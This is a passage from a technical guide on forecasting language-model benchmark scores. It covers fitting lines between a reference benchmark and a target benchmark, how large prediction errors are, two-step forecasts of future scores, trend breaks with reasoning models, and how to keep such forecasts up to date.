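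Adding benchmarks one at a time could have missed a better combination, but a search of all 142,506 sets of five from the 30 most promising benchmarks found the same best set.

The search chose the five benchmarks by their error on the same table later used to measure their accuracy, so these figures are not held-out results. Known scores again counted as zero error, which would make about 16% of the errors zero if every model had all five scores. The search also favors popular benchmarks, since a benchmark with few scores can help predict scores for only a few models. GPQA Diamond's place at the top is therefore good evidence that it was a useful reference for models released up to spring 2026, but weaker evidence that it is useful for the newest models, which nearly all score close to its maximum. Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend repeating the search when the table changes.

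### What makes a prediction reliable

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 factors that might affect the prediction error, either by comparing benchmarks or models, or by removing part of the data and predicting again. Eight had a significant effect on both error measures.

For the target benchmark, predictions were more accurate when:

- the models' scores on it were close together
- many models already had scores on it
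- at least one other benchmark had a correlation of 0.85 or more with it

For the new model, predictions were more accurate when:

- it was a reasoning model
- its scores were high
- at least one other model had a very similar pattern of scores
- more of its own scores were known
- the panel included recent models

A small spread in scores lowers the error partly by making even a guess of the average more accurate, so it doesn't necessarily make the line more useful. The number of models with target scores is easier to change. In a separate test on 23 benchmarks, raising it from 5 to 20 lowered the median error from 5.8 to 4.7 points and narrowed the 80% prediction interval from 32 points to 23. Most of the narrowing occurred between 5 and 10 models.

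Removing all the other benchmarks in the target's category, such as mathematics, did not significantly raise the prediction error, so a reference benchmark from another field can work well if its scores correlate with the target's. Removing the other models from the same developer had no significant effect either, but the result was close to the threshold on one measure (p = 0.011, with a cutoff of 0.01), so it is not good evidence that developers don't matter.

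A small neural network was also trained to estimate the likely error of each prediction from the amount of related data and how much the prediction methods disagreed. The 20% of predictions it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. A spreadsheet user can check reliability in a similar way by predicting the same score from two or three reference benchmarks and seeing whether the results agree.

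### Models stronger than the panel

The clearest evidence on stronger models comes from a slightly different problem, predicting a model's full score on a benchmark from its answers to a small sample of that benchmark's questions. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods for doing this on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each, and gave each new model only 50 questions.

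In one test, they fitted the methods to a random 75% of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, they fitted them to the weakest half and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. The table shows the average error, in points, for five of the methods.

| Method | Random models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on answers to 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
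| The same, with the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| GP-IRT, which estimates ability and question difficulty | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression was among the best methods for random models and among the worst for stronger ones. Even with 200 questions, its predictions for the stronger models were off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain score on the same number of questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction fails "just when it is most needed".

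Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that beat the plain sample score on average for stronger models. It predicts the new model's result on every question from how the older models did, and uses the predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose a model gets 60% of its 50 sampled questions right, and the predicted averages are 58% for those questions and 55% for the rest. The sample was probably about 3 points too easy, so on a long benchmark the estimate is about 57%. Even if the predictions are poor, the estimate stays close to the truth because it starts from the measured 60%.

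Some other methods also predict stronger models well. *Zipbench*, a 2026 paper on shortening benchmarks, reports an average error of 3.2 points for its method and 27.6 for a linear one when both are fitted to the weakest 75% of models and used to predict the rest. This test is easier than Zhang and colleagues' because the panel reaches closer to the strongest models, but both results show that methods differ greatly in how well they predict stronger models.

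A line between two benchmarks may fail by a different amount than the regression on 50 answers. That regression has 50 weights to estimate, which can reflect patterns of right and wrong answers that occur only in weak models, while a line has only one slope. But the line also lacks the protection that AIPW has. A score on Humanity's Last Exam is not a rough measurement of a coding score, so if the relationship between them changes for stronger models, nothing in the data corrects the prediction.

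If the new model can be run, testing it on a small sample of the target benchmark is often better than predicting its score from the regression line. The score on 50 random questions differed from the full benchmark score by less than 5 points on average, was just as accurate for stronger models, and didn't require a panel of other models. The line is most useful when the model isn't available or when running even 50 tasks would cost too much.

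### When to add a second reference

A single reference score can't separate a model's general level from its particular strengths. Two models might have the same score on a science exam, one because it is strong at everything and the other because it is unusually good at science. A second reference benchmark in a different field can distinguish them.

How much it helps depends on three correlations. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two references with the target, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, a regression on both has

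R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

If two reference benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.9 with the target, predicting from either one alone gives a typical error of 44% of the target's standard deviation. Using both lowers the error only to 41% if their correlation with each other is 0.95, but to 22% if it is 0.7. A second hard science exam would therefore add little to the first, while an equally good predictor from another field could add a lot.

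Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove a more general limit in *Certifiable Evaluation*. A set with fewer tests than the number of factors the scores depend on can't give a useful guarantee about scores on unseen tasks. They estimate eight factors in a table of 157 models and 86 tasks. Fewer tests can still give good predictions on average, because the first factor usually accounts for most of the variation, but the errors may be large for a model with unusual strengths.

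Smola's held-out results show the benefit of adding references where there are enough data to measure it.

| Data | R² with one reference | With five | With ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Text-embedding tests | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

These figures are for the selection method that Smola recommends. On the pooled benchmarks, another method found a better single reference, with an R² of 0.49, so part of the apparent gain from extra scores comes from a poor first choice. The subjects of one exam are so alike that a single reference already predicts most of the variation. Extra scores help more on the pooled benchmarks because those are more varied.

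Every added reference also reduces the number of models with a complete set of scores and adds another slope to estimate. If fewer than about 20 models have scores on both references and the target, fitting two separate lines and averaging their predictions, as BenchReg does, is safer. In the example with a correlation of 0.7 between the references, this average keeps most of the benefit, with a typical miss of 26%. With a larger panel, LINEST can fit both slopes together.

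The decision should rest on held-out errors, because R² on the fitted data never falls when a predictor is added. *CogBattery*, a 2026 study of language models on cognitive tasks, uses a suitable measure. It leaves out one family of models at a time, predicts that family's scores with and without the extra predictors, and calculates

gain = 1 − (error with the extra predictors) / (error without them)

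If adding a second reference reduces the error from 6 points to 5, the gain is 17%. The second reference is worth adding if the gain is positive for most developers and stays positive in a test by date. Zhu's gain from using three factors instead of one average was real but small, so a second reference that improves the fitted R² by a few hundredths may well add nothing for new models. The best candidate is usually a benchmark whose scores help explain the first line's residuals. For example, if Claude models keep scoring above a line that predicts coding from science, a second coding test is more likely to help than another science test.

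## Forecasting future scores from the reference benchmark

A fitted line can estimate the target score of a new model that already has a reference score. It can also help forecast the target score of a model that doesn't exist yet, but the forecaster then has to predict the reference score too, usually by extending a trend over time. The tests on newly released models in the previous section measured the error of the first kind of estimate. Forecasts for future models also include the error in the predicted reference score, which is often the larger of the two.

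### The error of a two-step forecast

Suppose the forecast of the reference score is wrong by e points, with a standard deviation of σ_x. The future model will also depart from the line by u points, with a standard deviation of s. If b is the slope, the target forecast is wrong by b · e + u. When the two errors are unrelated, their variances add, so the typical error is

√(b²σ_x² + s²)

With a reference error (σ_x) of 8 points, a slope of 0.9 and a residual spread (s) of 6 points, the total error is √(51.8 + 36), or 9.4 points. A 95% range would be about 18 points either side, compared with 12 for a model that already has a reference score. In this example, a better forecast of the reference score would help more than a better-correlated benchmark. Halving σ_x lowers the total error to 7.0 points, while halving s lowers it only to 7.8.

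These figures leave out the uncertainty in the line's height and slope. Including it in the ten-model coding example gives a typical error of 6.2 points at a reference score of 55.5. If 55.5 is itself a forecast with an error of 8 points, the typical error rises to 10.6 points.

The two errors may also be correlated. For example, a new training method could push a model's scores above the forecast on the reference and above the regression line on the target. If the correlation is ρ, the sum under the square root gains the term 2ρbσ_x s. In the first example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the typical error from 9.4 to 11.4 points. A correlation of −0.5, which could arise if developers trained specifically for the reference benchmark, lowers it to 6.7.

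People often want to forecast the best score at some future date instead of the score of a particular model. The line underestimates the best score, because the record belongs to whichever leading model happens to be unusually good at the target. If three models have the same reference score and their residuals are independent, the best of them should score about 0.85 × s above the line, or about 5 points if s is 6.

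If the target benchmark has a long record of scores, forecasters can extrapolate them directly, without a reference. The two-step forecast through the reference is more useful when the target has few scores. Ho and colleagues suggest using the trend in their general ability scale for such benchmarks, but they warn that direct extrapolation may be better when a single ability number describes the benchmark poorly.

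### Predicting agents from simpler tests

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), an early study of the first task, used simple tests to predict how well models would work as agents, taking many actions in a row. It condensed each model's scores on seven standard benchmarks, covering knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and short programming tasks, into three principal components. It then fitted an S-curve to predict scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks, from those components.

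Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on each target benchmark, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions came close to the actual scores, even though the models used for the fit were much weaker. HumanEval, a programming test, had a large weight in both predictions.

Three held-out scores are too few to measure an error rate, but another part of the study gives better evidence. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published fitted curves for several other tasks. Four months later, they tested the curves on 20 models released since then, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the curves extrapolated accurately. However, the method requires each new model's scores on standard benchmarks, so it could not forecast a model's performance before its release.

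### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, addressed the second task by comparing six ways to predict a future benchmark score. Two predict the score directly from release date or training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), using an S-curve. The other four first predict a measure of general ability from release date or compute, then predict the score from that measure. The measure is either the first principal component of benchmark scores or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer.

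Each two-step route first fits a straight line from date or compute to general ability, using only the models that set a new record. It then fits an S-curve from general ability to the target score, using all the models.

To test the routes, Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each route to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error in points, averaged over six benchmarks. This measure gives large misses extra weight.

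| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

This test included only record-setting models, so each figure depends on a few models and the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 could easily be luck. Some test periods lasted only two months, so a forecast for a year ahead should have a larger error.

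For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating while few developers still publish training compute. They forecast scores on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where a score of 1 matches a human expert). They ran 17 models on the first two with the same simple agent software. For RE-Bench, they used scores for eight models from METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own.

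The agent software greatly affected scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the paper's software and 62.2% with the best publicly known software. The paper therefore forecasts scores separately for a simple set-up and for the best available one, except on RE-Bench. The outcomes below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which also reports the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025.

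| | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score at the start of 2025 | 71.7% | 35% | 0.61 |
| Two-step forecast for January 2026, simple set-up | 54% | 55% | 0.73 |
| Two-step forecast for January 2026, best set-up | 87% | 66% | none |
| Survey median for the end of 2025 | 88% | 62% | 1.1 |
| Best score at the end of 2025 | 80.9% | 82% | 1.13 |

The forecasts for the best set-up were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench, compared with an error of 9.5 points in the earlier test. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that few people had yet tried to get the best performance from models on Cybench, so their data for that forecast probably understated what models could do. The RE-Bench forecast was 0.40 too low, although the final score covers only five of the seven problems. The simple set-up forecasts for the other two benchmarks can't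 be checked against these records, which come from different software.

Using the best score from the start of 2025 as the forecast would have missed by 9 points on SWE-bench Verified, 47 points on Cybench and 0.52 on RE-Bench. The two-step forecasts did better on all three, but by a large margin only on Cybench. They were about as accurate as the survey on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and much less accurate on RE-Bench. A statistical forecast with a published method is easier to check and repeat than a survey, but these results don't show that it is more accurate.

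Optimistic forecasts for SWE-bench Verified scores were common. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach fixed levels. They expected a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. In June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and two models with restricted access at about 94% and 95%. If these mostly self-reported scores are right, the record passed 90% within about three months of the forecast date. They forecast human-level performance on RE-Bench for December 2026, about a year too late. The interval for that date ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which was wide enough that the actual date was likely to fall inside it.

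### Predicting time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Because the time horizon has no upper limit, forecasters usually predict its logarithm. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their ability scale to the log of the time horizon, using a random sample of about 60% of the models that had both measures. On the remaining models, R² was 0.85.

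Ho and colleagues then tried single benchmarks as the reference. The logit of a model's GPQA Diamond score gave an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but only about ten models had both measurements. If they split those models the same way, the 0.97 comes from about four test models, and they warn that so few points can easily produce a high R².

Of the 38 benchmarks, 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few to test. The other 18 had a median R² of 0.62. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench did worse than guessing the average. Six benchmarks beat the combined ability scale, but none had more than 13 models, about half as many as the scale had. The scale is therefore the safer predictor here, mainly because it covers more models.

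The fitted relationship is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

GPT-5's ability of 2.65 gives a predicted time horizon of about 181 minutes. The predicted horizon grows exponentially with ability, so an ability estimate that is 0.1 too high makes it 45% too long.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' ability had been rising by 0.55 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, the predicted time horizon doubles about every four months. They extended the trend to October 2028 and predicted an ability of around 4.4 and a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The equation above gives about 11 weeks for an ability of 4.4 and about 17 weeks for 4.5, so even rounding the ability score noticeably changes a forecast this far ahead.

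### When the trend changes

A two-step forecast also fails if the reference benchmark's trend changes. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the best models released before September 2024 and extended it over the following year. They chose that date, the start of the reasoning era, as the hardest one for the test. The line came out slightly too low, and every model that set a new record after that date was a reasoning model.

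The best-fitting date for a change in the trend is April 2024, with ability rising by 0.35 a year before it and 0.69 a year after. This is weak evidence of an acceleration on its own, because the same procedure found one in 38% of simulated datasets that had none. April 2024 is also five months before the first reasoning models came out, although Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a break in the same month.

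Later data make the acceleration much clearer. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models on its capabilities index. Scores rose 14 points a year for the 13 reasoning models and 6 points a year for the 10 non-reasoning ones.

Extending the non-reasoning line from February 2025, when GPT-4.5 came out, to June 2026 would have given a forecast of 143.7, but Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 that month. How much this 19-point error affects the forecast for a target benchmark depends on how steeply the target's scores rise with the index. With the steepness and difficulty that Epoch AI estimated for two benchmarks (see the section on floors and ceilings), the error would have lowered the expected score from 80% to 47% on WeirdML and from 97% to 41% on ARC-AGI.

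Epoch AI calculated a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model by refitting its newer trend line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the scatter of models around each line. For the end of September 2026, almost four months after the last model in the fit, the trend is 166.1 and the interval is 162.7 to 171.8. GPT-6 Astra came out that month, and both of its index values, 166 and later 169, are within the interval. This result is encouraging for forecasts a few months ahead, but it is weak evidence for the accuracy of forecasts several years ahead.

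### What breaks the line between two benchmarks

A prediction can be wrong even when the reference score is forecast perfectly, because the relationship between the two benchmarks may change. The most common problem is extrapolation. A future model is usually stronger than every model in the panel, so its reference score lies beyond the fitted range, where the prediction depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

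New training methods can raise one score and not the other. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived on Epoch's capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index, but a measure based on the second version of WeirdML showed no acceleration. If the capabilities index went from rising 6 points a year to 14 while WeirdML kept rising at the same rate, each index point would correspond to less than half as much progress on WeirdML as before. A line fitted to older models would then predict WeirdML scores that are too high for new ones.

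Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML was different because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training for. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. A reference benchmark built on such tasks may therefore predict scores poorly on benchmarks that need human judgment.

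A saturated reference benchmark also limits the forecast. If the best model already scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond and the slope is 0.9, the line can't predict a target score more than 3.3 points above its prediction for that model, however strong future models become. Measures without a maximum score can also run out of hard tasks. According to Globaia, METR's longest time horizon in April 2026 was about 17 hours, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as less reliable.

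Developers may also work harder on one of the two benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that many laboratories optimize their models for SWE-bench Verified and that some people's job is to raise the score. The line predicts target scores that are too high if developers start to concentrate on the reference, and too low if they start to concentrate on the target. It still works if they had already put the same effort into the models in the panel.

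Finally, someone may revise a benchmark after the forecast. *AI 2027* forecast a score on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, but *Checking in on AI-2027* points out that a successor, OSWorld-Verified, has since replaced it. Scores on the new version aren't a fair test of a forecast for the old one. Recorded results can change too. Epoch AI first gave 66.3% as the best OSWorld score of 2025 and later corrected it to 72.6%. The survey's median forecast was 60%, so the correction increased its error from about 6 points to 13.

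### A target that is still near zero

Some of the most important benchmarks are so hard at first that every model scores close to zero. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural plans, animated advertisements and 3D models. Human reviewers judge whether each result is at least as good as the paid professional's work. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

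A line fitted to the early scores could not have usefully forecast this rise. A score of 2.5% is six successes out of 240 projects, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 5%. The table shows seven models from before the rise, with index values from Epoch AI and success rates from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

| Model | Epoch AI's index | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 145.8 | 0.83% |
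| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 2.08% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 3.75% |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 1.67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 1.25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 2.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 4.17% |

The correlation is 0.53. Claude Fable 5 later scored 162.5 on the index, and a straight line fitted to the seven models predicts that it would succeed on 4.6% of the projects. The 95% prediction interval ends at 10%, but the actual score was 15.8%. The interval was too narrow because scores near zero have little room to vary, which makes the residuals small.

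Fitting the line to the logits of the success rates gives a prediction of 6.0%, with an interval from 0.5% to 43%. The interval contains the actual score, but it also contains nearly every outcome under debate. The data don't show whether the slope is positive. A larger panel would have helped only a little as long as all the scores were between two and ten projects out of 240.

The rise looks less sudden in logits. The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% took about eight months and equals 2.0 logits. The increase from 15.8% to 41.3% took about five months and equals 1.3 logits. Both rates are roughly 0.25 logits a month. Progress may therefore have been fairly steady, but nobody could have measured its rate from the first few scores.

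Changes in the test set-up account for some of the increase. At first, agents could spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a later set-up with a budget of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticizes the work before submission. A line fitted to scores from the old set-up would not have predicted this part of the increase, even if it had described the models perfectly.

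The Center for AI Safety had a similar problem when it built an automated judge to replace the human reviewers. The judge was accurate for weak models but passed too much work from stronger ones. The center had adjusted it to pass about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, in line with the human verdicts. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human reviewers passed 6.25% and 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

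Time horizons would not have solved the problem either. They rest on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, but the success rate on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer.

While scores on a target benchmark are near zero, a more sensitive measure of the same work is a better choice for y. The Remote Labor Index also has an Elo rating, based on reviewers' comparisons of two agents' results on the same project, so an agent can get credit for better work before any client would accept it. Scale Labs reports that these ratings rose steadily with newer models even while almost every project still failed. A line fitted to the Elo ratings could show whether agents are improving, but finding the rating that corresponds to a 40% success rate would take more data.

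### Keeping a forecast up to date

A forecast is easiest to judge if its author decides in advance how to publish, check and retire it.

1. **Date the fit.** Record the date, the models in the panel, the benchmark versions and the test set-up. Say whether the forecast is for a particular model or for the best score at a given time.
2. **State the range.** Give the lowest and highest reference scores in the panel, and mark every prediction outside them. Epoch AI's trend table has a column that does this for dates.
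3. **Publish the interval.** Include the error in the reference forecast as well as the scatter around the line.
4. **Refit after each release.** When a new model has both scores, first record how far the old forecast missed, then add the model to the panel. Keep the old forecasts, because a refitted line moves toward the new score and hides part of the miss.
5. **Stop when the errors drift to one side.** If the line is still right, five misses in a row on the same side should happen about one time in 16, and six about one time in 32. Count close relatives of the same model only once.

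The size of the misses matters as well as their direction. If the typical residual is 6 points, the average miss over four independent models should usually be within 6 points of zero. A larger average miss suggests that the relationship has changed, though uncertainty about the slope could also explain it if the models are far outside the fitted range.

In the Remote Labor Index example, the next three models all scored above the logit line, by 2 points for GPT-5.5, 4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10 for Claude Fable 5. Three misses would all fall on the same side by chance one time in four, so the direction alone is weak evidence that the line is biased. Adding the first two models to the fit raises the slope by nearly half and the prediction for Claude Fable 5 from 6% to 10%, which is still too low.

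If the forecasts keep missing in the same direction after several refits, the older models are probably skewing the fitted line. The forecaster can then start a new panel from the point where the relationship changed, as Epoch AI did when it separated reasoning models from earlier ones. The new panel will be small at first, so its intervals will be wide.
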